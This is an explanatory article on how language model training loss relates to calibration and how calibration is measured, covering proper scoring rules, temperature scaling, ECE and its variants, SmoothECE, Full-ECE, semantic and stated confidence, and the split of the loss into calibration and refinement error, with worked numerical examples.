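# Training loss and calibration in language models, and how calibration is measured during training

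## What are training loss and calibration, and why might one follow the other?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training loss and calibration are two ways of grading those probabilities. The loss is lower when the model gave more probability to the text that actually came next, and training works by reducing it. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the things it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes a "folklore belief in some quarters" that minimizing the right kind of loss produces calibrated predictions. This belief has a mathematical basis, but the mathematics proves a weaker claim.

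### From logits to loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the prompt "So long and thanks for" as their running example, and for teaching purposes they shrink the vocabulary to four tokens: "all", "the", "your" and "that". (Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands.) For each token the network computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. Here the logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. A function known as the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

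p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

where z_i is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. The result is 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing.

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the same as for a blind guess among four equally likely options. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 nats and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, so the loss is large when the model is confidently wrong, and it has no upper limit. How the model spread the remaining probability over the wrong tokens doesn't affect the loss.

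Training loss is the average of this quantity over the tokens of the training data. It is also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. At every position, the model receives the true preceding text, regardless of what it would have predicted. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

Held-out loss is the same calculation on text not used in training. Training loss can be lower than held-out loss because a network can memorize its training examples without getting better at predicting new text. Błasiok and colleagues point out that earlier image classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fit them completely, so lowering the training loss was very different from lowering the test loss. Many large language models, by contrast, go through a massive dataset about once. Each batch is therefore nearly new text when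 its loss is computed, which makes the training loss a fair estimate of the held-out loss. This is no longer true when training repeats the same examples several times, as fine-tuning on a small dataset often does.

Accuracy is a cruder measure than training loss or calibration. It is the share of cases in which the model's top choice was right, regardless of how probable the model made that choice. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 on the right token both count as correct, but the loss is 0.67 nats in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The loss can therefore fall a long way while accuracy stays the same.

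### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own top prediction, 0.44 in the example above. We can judge whether a confidence of 0.44 is right only by looking at many predictions together. Statisticians first worked out how to do this for weather forecasts.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, describes a test that takes all the days on which a forecaster put the chance of rain at 30% and counts how often it rained. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on about 30% of those days and the same match holds at 10%, 60% and every other value the forecaster uses. If it rained on only 20% of those days, someone who relies on the forecasts might do best to read "30%" as 20%.

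Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, carry the idea over to classifiers. Given 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration can't be measured exactly from a finite sample, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share the same value. All practical measures of calibration are therefore approximations.

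For language models, we must also choose what counts as the prediction. The simplest choice is the next token. This is also the most useful choice for multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single letter and the probabilities on A, B, C and D are the model's probabilities for the four answers. Free-form answers are harder. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a whole sentence, so no single token's probability is its confidence in the answer.

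A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being good. Dawid mentions a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day. Where it rains on 30% of days, a daily forecast of 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Now suppose three forecasters work in a town where observable conditions indicate a 90% chance of rain on a quarter of days and a 10% chance on the rest, which still averages out to 30%.

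| Forecaster | Chance of rain stated | Right about rain or no rain | Calibrated? | Average log loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base-rate | 30% every day | 70% | Yes | 0.61 |
| Careful | 90% on wet-looking days, 10% on others | 90% | Yes | 0.33 |
| Overconfident | 99% on wet-looking days, 1% on others | 90% | No | 0.47 |

The careful and overconfident forecasters predict rain on exactly the same days, so they have the same accuracy but different losses. The overconfident forecaster has a lower loss than the base-rate forecaster but worse calibration. Someone who started by predicting the base rate, then learned to read the sky but became overconfident, would see their loss fall by 0.14 nats while their calibration worsened. Loss can therefore fall while calibration worsens, even in a simple example with two outcomes and no neural network.

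### Why the loss should push toward calibration

The reason to expect a link at all is that the log loss is a *proper* loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology, where Brier in 1950 looked for a way of scoring forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of a forecaster who states the distribution P when outcomes really follow Q. The score is proper if

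S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that nobody can do better on average than by stating the truth. It is strictly proper if the truth is the only forecast that does this well. The log loss is strictly proper. So is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0).

One biased coin is enough to see it work. Say the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and a forecaster states a probability q of heads. The expected log loss is

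L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of the average loss is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero when 0.3q = 0.7(1 − q), or q = 0.7. The slope is negative below 0.7 and positive above it, so any other forecast has a higher average loss. The average loss is 0.69 nats for a forecast of 0.5, 0.61 for 0.7, 0.76 for 0.9, and 1.39 for 0.99, so it rises quickly with overconfidence. The 0.61 nats that remain at the best forecast come from the randomness of the coin, and no forecaster can remove them.

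Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. For the same coin, the expected difference is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. A forecaster graded this way does best by saying heads is certain, and a network trained this way would learn to do the same.

Next-token prediction extends the coin example to more than two outcomes. For each context there is some true distribution over what comes next, and Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that the expected log loss is lowest if and only if the model's distribution matches it. A model that matched it would be calibrated, because its probabilities would equal the true frequencies. A more local version of the argument applies even to models that are far from perfect. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on some set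 of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its test loss. If the questions are yes-or-no, moving from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats per question, and one might hope that a long training run would make such a simple correction.

It is a hope and not a guarantee, because training never reaches the global optimum and works only from the training set.

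### Temperature

If a model's probabilities are too extreme or too timid across the board, there is a cheap repair. Divide every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. Jurafsky and Martin show the effect on the four-token example:

| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
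| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the most likely token, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and moves the distribution toward uniform. Neither changes the ranking of the tokens.

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's calibration using the same temperature setting that makes generated text more predictable when low and more varied when high. Guo and colleagues freeze the trained network, run it on a held-out validation set, and choose the single temperature T that gives the lowest log loss there. An overconfident network gets a T above 1. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the predictions, so the top prediction and the accuracy stay the same. Because T is the only number to fit, the search takes a fraction of a second.

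Temperature scaling works surprisingly well for such a crude method. Guo and colleagues tested it on a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories. It cut the average gap between the network's confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. The method assumes that later inputs resemble the validation set. It also cannot do much for a model that is overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another, because it uses a single temperature T, and any value that helps with the first kind hurts on the second.

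### The stages of training

Developers train a modern language model in stages, and the loss does not mean the same thing in all of them.

- **Pretraining:** the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and the result is a base model.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** training continues with the same next-token loss on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses.
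- **Preference training:** people (usually) compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model produces its own answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. The argument from proper losses applies to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning because the model is fitting a distribution of text in both, although fine-tuning uses a curated set of responses instead of general web text. The argument does not apply to stages that train the model toward a preference or a reward. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a model gets the highest expected score by always giving the most likely answer. A model that does this with probability 1 has a confidence of 1, regardless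 of how often it is right.

### Who relies on the probabilities

Guo and colleagues say that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence, and that an automated diagnosis system should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both rules compare confidence with a threshold, so inflated confidence can keep the system from turning to the other sensors or the doctor when it should.

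Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a test scoring rule that can be used to calculate how many points a model loses through miscalibration. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and a model that is 92% confident will answer. If answers at that confidence are right only 80% of the time, the model averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point per question, when it could have earned 0 by saying "I don't know".

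The training loss that engineers monitor is averaged over every token in the batch, including punctuation, so correcting a model's overconfidence on some questions may barely change it. If a model is 92% confident in its answers to those questions but only 80% are correct, lowering its confidence to 80% would reduce the loss by about 0.07 nats per question, counting each answer simply as right or wrong. If one token in a thousand is such an answer, the average loss would fall by 0.00007 nats.

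## How is a language model's calibration measured?

A model can become overconfident on some questions while its average loss hardly changes, so researchers measure calibration separately from loss. They must choose a formula for comparing probabilities with outcomes and decide which of the model's many probabilities to put into it. Either choice can affect whether the model is judged well calibrated.

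### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The oldest tool for measuring calibration is the reliability diagram, which *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces to meteorologists who by 1920 were grouping rain forecasts by stated probability and counting how often it rained in each group. For a language model, an evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram alone doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a sharp dip in accuracy may come from only a few predictions.

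Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by how many predictions are in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the share that were correct and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions and we use three bins of equal width:

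| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.33 | 40 | 0.30 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 60 | 0.50 | 27 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 78 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.095. Subtracting overall accuracy (0.605) from overall confidence (0.66) would give only 0.055, because the model's underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets some of its overconfidence in the other two.

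Several variants change one part of this formula. Maximum calibration error takes the largest gap, 0.12 in the example, instead of the average. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters most, but a bin with five predictions can easily have the largest gap by chance. Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. It is 0.100 in the example.

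Equal-count binning uses the same formula but sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. This helps when most confidences are close to 1, since equal-width bins would put nearly all the predictions in the top bin. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) used 100 equal-count bins to compare image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

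Class-wise ECE measures calibration for every possible answer, not only the model's top choice. For each answer k, it compares the probabilities the model gave k across all questions with how often k was correct. It then averages the resulting errors over all K answers.

### What can go wrong with ECE

Errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose the top bin holds 50 predictions with a confidence of 0.70, of which 45 are correct, and 50 with a confidence of 0.98, of which 39 are correct. The model is underconfident by 20 points on the first group and overconfident by the same amount on the second. But the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.84, so it adds nothing to the ECE. Narrower bins would separate the two groups and reveal the errors.

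Changing the bins can't reveal errors that cancel out at the same confidence. A model might be 80% confident on both geography and law questions, but right 90% of the time on geography and only 70% on law. With equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated overall. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes a stricter property, multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many chosen groups as well as overall. A simple version of this check for language models is to report the ECE separately for each subject.

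ECE can also jump when the predictions barely change. Gopalan and Hu give an example that amounts to two yes-or-no questions, one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 50% on both is perfectly calibrated, because half of its 50% forecasts come true. If the model instead says 49% for the first question and 51% for the second, the exact ECE compares each forecast with its own outcome. Both are off by 0.49, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.49. With equal-width bins, the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An odd number puts both forecasts in the middle bin, where they average out to an ECE of 0, while an even number puts a boundary at 50%, which separates them and gives 0.49.

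*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines how fundamental this problem is and fully characterizes ECE's discontinuities. The jump may not always be a defect. Suppose someone can either bet on an answer, winning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or take a safe payment of 0.75. If they take the 51% at face value, they will choose the safe payment. If they notice that the answer is always "yes" when the prediction is 51%, they will bet on "yes" and win 1. The jump in ECE reflects this missed opportunity.

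Gopalan and Hu describe a general result of this kind for decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It bounds the most that someone could lose, across all such decisions, by taking the model's probabilities at face value instead of using them in the best possible way. This worst-case loss is at least ECE² and at most 2 × ECE, so for an exact ECE of 0.095 it is between 0.009 and 0.19. The result is a good reason to care about ECE if people will act on the probabilities. It is less helpful to an engineer watching a training run, who doesn't want the calibration curve to jump because the last digits of the model's predictions changed.

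ECE also measures the calibration of only the top prediction. Suppose a model always gives its top choice of four options 60% and is right 60% of the time. It gives the other 40% to whichever option comes next alphabetically, although the three remaining options are equally likely to be correct. Its ECE is zero, even though its second choice is correct only about 13% of the time. Class-wise ECE can detect some errors of this kind.

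### Why a perfectly calibrated model does not score zero

In a small sample, even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero. A fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 50 times out of 100, and ECE counts every such deviation as an error because it takes the absolute value of each gap.

We can calculate the size of this effect. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes n yes-or-no forecasts, spread evenly over ten bins between 0 and 1. Each bin then holds N = n/10 forecasts. In a bin where the forecasts are close to p, the share of events that happen has a mean of p and a standard deviation of

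√(p(1 − p)/N).

With a reasonably large N, the deviation from p roughly follows a normal distribution. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap in the bin is therefore

0.80 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

The ECE averages these gaps over the bins. At the ten bin midpoints (0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95), √(p(1 − p)) averages 0.40, which gives

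expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × 0.40/√N = 0.32/√N.

With 1,000 forecasts in ten bins, each bin holds 100 forecasts, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.03. With 100,000 forecasts, a hundred times as many, the expected ECE falls by a factor of ten, to about 0.003. Using more bins raises it. With 1,000 forecasts in 100 bins, each bin holds only ten forecasts, and the same forecaster would get an ECE of about 0.10.

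The evaluator is therefore caught between two opposite biases. Wide bins hide errors that cancel, which pushes the ECE down, and narrow bins add noise, which pushes it up. Minderer and colleagues show that the upward bias also depends on accuracy. For the squared gap in a bin with n_i predictions, they derive a bias of

(Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[A, C]) / n_i,

where A is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. The variance of A is largest when accuracy is 50% and shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. By the approximation above, a bin of 100 perfectly calibrated predictions has an expected gap of 0.040 at 50% accuracy but only 0.017 at 95%. A model that became more accurate during training could therefore show a falling ECE even if it was perfectly calibrated throughout.

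This bias can reverse a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for a family of image models after temperature scaling, and found a nearly straight line. The number of bins determined whether the line sloped up or down, and therefore whether the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated.

A simulation can estimate the noise floor for a particular test. Each run uses the model's actual confidences but marks each prediction correct at random, with probability equal to its confidence. The simulated model is perfectly calibrated by construction, so its average ECE over many runs is what the real model would get from noise alone.

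### Measures without bins

Smooth calibration error avoids bins. Write f for a prediction between 0 and 1 and y for the outcome, 1 or 0. (For a model's top prediction, f is the confidence and y is 1 if the prediction was correct.) Błasiok and colleagues give the definition as

smCE = the largest possible value of E[(y − f) × η(f)],

where η is a function that assigns a weight between −1 and 1 to each prediction and is not allowed to change faster than the prediction itself: |η(u) − η(v)| ≤ |u − v|.

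The difference y − f is positive when the event happened more often than the forecasts implied. The average is largest when η is positive where the forecasts were too low and negative where they were too high. If η could be any function with values between −1 and 1, the maximum would be the exact ECE. The speed limit prevents η from changing abruptly between nearby forecasts. In the example with forecasts of 49% and 51%, the weights on the two predictions can differ by at most 0.02, so the smooth calibration error is 0.0049, compared with an ECE of 0.49. More generally, Gopalan and Hu prove that moving the predictions by an average of δ changes the smooth calibration error by at most 2δ.

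This makes it a stable number to track, but it isn't something you can read off a reliability diagram. Błasiok and Nakkiran designed SmoothECE to do both jobs. Instead of bins, they use a weighted average at each point t between 0 and 1. Predictions close to t get the most weight, and the weight K_σ(t, f) falls off along a bell curve of width σ, with an adjustment at the edges of the range. They then add up the absolute values:

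smECE_σ = ∫ |E[K_σ(t, f) × (y − f)]| dt, for t from 0 to 1.

A wider curve smooths more and never gives a higher smECE_σ. Błasiok and Nakkiran use this to choose the width without tuning, by finding the one value of σ at which smECE_σ equals σ and reporting that value. A badly calibrated model therefore gets more smoothing than a well-calibrated one. In their opening example, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161, and SmoothECE is 0.138 with an uncertainty of 0.016.

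A SmoothECE value can be interpreted through the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. SmoothECE is at least half this distance and at most twice its square root, so a SmoothECE of 0.02 implies a distance between 0.0001 and 0.04. That range is wide, but exact ECE has no upper limit that shrinks with the distance. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proves that ECE is never smaller than the distance to calibration and can stay near 0.5 while the distance shrinks to zero.

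Smoothing isn't always better than binning. Błasiok and Nakkiran tested their method on Finnish rain forecasts that came only in multiples of 10%, and they say that one bin per forecast value is perfectly reasonable in such cases. SmoothECE also doesn't remove sampling noise, because it still takes absolute values. Papers that report "smooth ECE" should say which version they mean, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different "Smooth ECE" that has a fixed kernel width of 0.01 and smooths the outcomes instead of the differences y − f.

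The Brier score, the average of (f − y)², needs neither bins nor smoothing, but it measures something broader than calibration. The three rain forecasters from the earlier example score as follows:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base-rate | 30% every day | 0 | 0.210 |
| Careful | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.090 |
| Overconfident | 99% or 1% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The overconfident forecaster gets a much better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated base-rate forecaster because the Brier score also rewards discrimination, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. This is useful for judging forecasts overall, but it makes calibration hard to measure separately, because a model that gets better at its task will usually get a better Brier score whether or not its calibration has changed. Minderer and colleagues found that the Brier score and log loss of their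 image models were highly correlated with classification error. To compare calibration, they fitted a line predicting each score from the error and measured how far each model was from the line.

### The next token of real text

All these formulas take a list of predictions and outcomes, and a language model can supply such a list in at least four ways. (Entropy calibration, which compares the model's entropy on its own text with its loss on human text, is a separate idea that doesn't involve right and wrong answers.)

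Next-token calibration is the measure closest to what pretraining optimizes. An evaluator runs the model over held-out text and checks its top prediction at each position against the token that comes next. Nobody has to write questions or label anything, and the evaluator can easily collect hundreds of thousands of predictions. Neighboring tokens are not independent, though, so the results are somewhat noisier than they would be with the same number of independent predictions.

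Measuring calibration only on the top token can leave out most of what the model will write. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the earlier example gave its top token, "all", a probability of 0.44, so with sampling it will write something else 56% of the time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Full-ECE* that a calibration measure for language models should therefore cover the whole distribution.

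Class-wise ECE covers it in principle, with each token in the vocabulary as its own class, but most tokens are too rare. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of the tokens in the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared between one and ten times. Their alternative, Full-ECE, pools all the tokens. Every probability the model gives to every token at every position goes into a shared set of bins, and the formula simplifies to

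Full-ECE = (1/N) × Σ_m |hits_m − mass_m|,

where N is the number of positions, mass_m is the sum of all the probabilities in bin m, and hits_m is the number of those probabilities that belonged to the token that actually came next. If the model gave out probabilities between 0.1 and 0.2 that add up to 5,000, about 5,000 of those tokens should turn out to be the right one.

Pooling makes Full-ECE much less sensitive to the number of bins than class-wise ECE. Liu and colleagues varied the number of bins from 5 to 500 on two models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The standard deviation of class-wise ECE was 41% of its average for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one. For Full-ECE, it was about 8% for both.

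An earlier paper on machine translation, *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), warns that applying ECE by treating every probability in the vocabulary as an independent prediction is incorrect and uninformative. One problem is that nearly all the probabilities at any position are close to zero and nearly all of those tokens don't appear, so the average error over all of them would be close to zero for almost any model. Full-ECE avoids this by dividing by the number of positions instead of the number of probabilities. Errors can still cancel, though. If a model gives too much probability to "the" and too little to "a", the two errors can offset each other when both probabilities fall in the same bin.

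### The option letter

For multiple-choice questions, *FIRST* (2024) restricts the model's answer to a single token: A, B, C or D. It takes the most probable letter as the prediction and that letter's probability as the confidence, then computes an ordinary binned expected calibration error (ECE). This requires an answer key and one pass through the model per question.

The model may give some probability to tokens that are not options, such as "The" or a line break. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the softmax to only the logits of the four answer letters, so that the four probabilities add up to 1. If a model gives C a probability of 0.42 and the four letters together 0.60, its confidence is 0.42 without this step and 0.70 with it. The step can therefore determine whether a model that hasn't learned the answer format looks underconfident, but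 papers don't always describe it.

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead compute the model's perplexity on each candidate answer (the exponential of its average loss per token) and normalize the results into a probability distribution over the options. Two evaluations that report "ECE on multiple choice" for the same questions can therefore calculate confidence differently.

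### The meaning of a free answer

There are many ways to word a free answer, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the model's confidence by asking repeatedly and counting. Their protocol for semantic calibration runs as follows:

1. Put five example questions and answers in the prompt, written in the style the model should use.
2. Sample 50 answers at temperature 1.
3. Reduce each answer to a short standard form. For a full-sentence answer, a second language model extracts the key phrase. For a short mathematical answer, simple text processing is enough.
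4. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Outside mathematics, the second model also judges whether, for example, "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" are the same answer.
5. Take the largest group as the model's prediction and its share of the 50 samples as the confidence. Check the prediction against the reference answer.
6. Do this for 10,000 questions, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and compute SmoothECE.

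The temperature must be 1 because any other setting would change the shares. For the last step, Nakkiran and colleagues fix the smoothing width at 0.05 instead of using the automatic choice. This weakens the mathematical guarantee, but they do it to make the results easier to compare with a binned ECE that uses bins of width 0.05.

The confidence here is an estimate. If the model would give an answer 70% of the time in the long run, that answer's share of 50 samples has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Picking the largest group also biases the estimate slightly upward. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger group will average about 56% of the 50 samples by chance, so a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by about 6 points on such questions. More samples would reduce these errors, but 50 samples on 10,000 questions already means generating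 half a million answers, many of which a second model must process.

Jin and colleagues use a similar procedure, which they call Sem-ECE and credit to Wang and colleagues (2026). They also sample and cluster answers, and treat each cluster's frequency as the model's confidence in that cluster's answer.

### Confidence stated in words

Perhaps the simplest way to find out how confident a model is is to ask it. The evaluator requests an answer and a probability, reads both from the text, and compares the stated probabilities with how often the answers were right. This works with any chatbot and needs only one generation per question.

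It is much less clear what the number represents. The model produces "90%" the same way it produces any other text, and the number need not match the model's token probabilities or how often it would repeat the answer. Huang and colleagues caution that it is still poorly understood whether such statements truly measure the model's confidence. We can still test them for calibration, since that only requires comparing the stated numbers with outcomes. If the model uses only a few round numbers, giving each stated value its own bin is better than smoothing, as with the Finnish forecasters.

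### One question, four confidences

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia. The following invented numbers show how the four methods can disagree even when each is applied correctly.

We first give the model a page of quiz questions that stops just after asking for the capital of Australia. The real text continues with "Canberra", but the model's most likely next token is "The", with a probability of 0.46, because many answers begin "The capital of Australia is". We then offer Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth as options A to D. The model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.18, 0.03, 0.63 and 0.06, which sum to 0.90, so its normalized confidence in C is 0.70. Next, we sample 50 free answers, of which 29 mean Canberra, 17 Sydney and 4 Melbourne. Finally, we ask the model for an answer and a probability, and it writes "Canberra, 95%".

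| What is being calibrated | Prediction | Confidence | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next token | "The" | 0.46 | No |
| Option letter | C | 0.70 | Yes |
| Meaning | Canberra | 0.58 | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Canberra | 0.95 | Yes |

All four of these numbers could be perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone can't show which is the model's real confidence. Gopalan and Hu give the example of two calibrated weather forecasters, one of whom puts the chance of rain at 60% on a day when the other puts it at 30%. This is possible because each one's forecasts are checked against a different set of days. Similarly, the 0.70 is calibrated if the model is right on 70% of the multiple-choice questions where its confidence is 0.70, and the 0.95 is calibrated if it is right 95% of the time when it writes "95%". Good calibration on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on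 another.

The methods also differ in what an evaluator must have:

| What is being calibrated | Labels | Work per question | Access to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next token | None beyond the held-out text | One pass, covering every token in the text | Top token's probability, or all logits for Full-ECE |
| Option letter | Answer key | One pass | Logits of the option letters |
| Meaning | Reference answers and a way to group answers by meaning | 50 sampled answers | Text, with temperature set to 1 |
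| Stated confidence | Reference answers | One answer | Text |

A developer with a saved checkpoint can use any of these methods, though measuring stated confidence makes little sense for a base model that doesn't yet follow instructions reliably. Outsiders who can only read a model's text can't measure its next-token calibration, and they can't follow the protocol for semantic calibration unless they control the temperature.

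## How much of the loss is calibration error?

Any proper loss is exactly the sum of two errors. Calibration error comes from stating probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies. Refinement error is the loss that would remain if every stated probability were corrected to match those frequencies. A checkpoint can therefore have a lower loss than an earlier one and still be worse calibrated, if its refinement error fell by more than its calibration error rose.

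### Splitting the loss in two

Take a model that answers yes-or-no questions. Collect all the cases where it gave "yes" the probability p, and let c be the share of those cases where the answer really was yes. The average log loss in this group is

−c ln p − (1 − c) ln(1 − p).

If the model had stated c instead of p, the average would have been the entropy of c:

H(c) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c).

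Subtracting the second from the first leaves

KL(c ‖ p) = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from stating p when the true rate is c. It is zero when p equals c and positive otherwise. Averaging over all the groups gives

log loss = E[KL(c ‖ p)] + E[H(c)],

where the first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error. The same steps work for the Brier score, with (p − c)² as the calibration term and c(1 − c) as the refinement term.

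For next-token prediction, p and c are distributions over the entire vocabulary. A group contains every context in which the model predicted exactly the same p, and c is the distribution of the tokens that followed. This is a stricter standard than ECE for the top prediction.

The idea comes from weather forecasting. According to *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), Sanders was apparently the first to split the Brier score this way, in 1963. In 1973, Murphy split the refinement term into the uncertainty of the outcome minus "resolution", which measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. DeGroot and Fienberg then generalized the decomposition to every proper score for two outcomes, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended it to any finite number of outcomes.

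According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), calibration error used to be called validity or reliability, and refinement error was called sharpness or resolution. The term "resolution" is confusing because Sanders used it for an error, which should be small, while Murphy used it for a gain, which should be large.

Refinement error itself has two sources. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, write the log loss as

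E[KL(C ‖ S)] + I(Y; X | S) + H(Y | X),

where X is the input, S is the model's prediction, C is the true distribution among cases with that prediction, and Y is the outcome. The middle term is the information about the outcome that was in the input but didn't make it into the prediction. The last term is the randomness that remains even for someone who makes perfect use of the input. Recalibration can remove only the first term, because it works from the prediction and never looks at the input again.

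### Three checkpoints

Suppose a set of yes-or-no questions contains two equally common types. The answer is "yes" 80% of the time for the first type and 20% of the time for the second, so half of all the answers are "yes". Nothing about a question other than its type helps predict the answer.

Checkpoint A can't distinguish the types and predicts 0.5 for every case. Its loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. Half of the cases are positive, so it is perfectly calibrated and all of its loss is refinement error.

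Checkpoint B has learned to tell them apart, but it says 0.9 for the first type and 0.1 for the second. Its loss on the first type is

−0.8 ln 0.9 − 0.2 ln 0.1 = 0.084 + 0.461 = 0.545 nats,

and the second type gives the same figure by symmetry. If it had stated the true rates of 0.8 and 0.2, its loss would have been −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500. The other 0.044 nats are calibration error.

Checkpoint C separates the types equally well but says 0.98 and 0.02.

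| Checkpoint | Stated | True rate | Log loss | Refinement error | Calibration error | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 | 0.10 |
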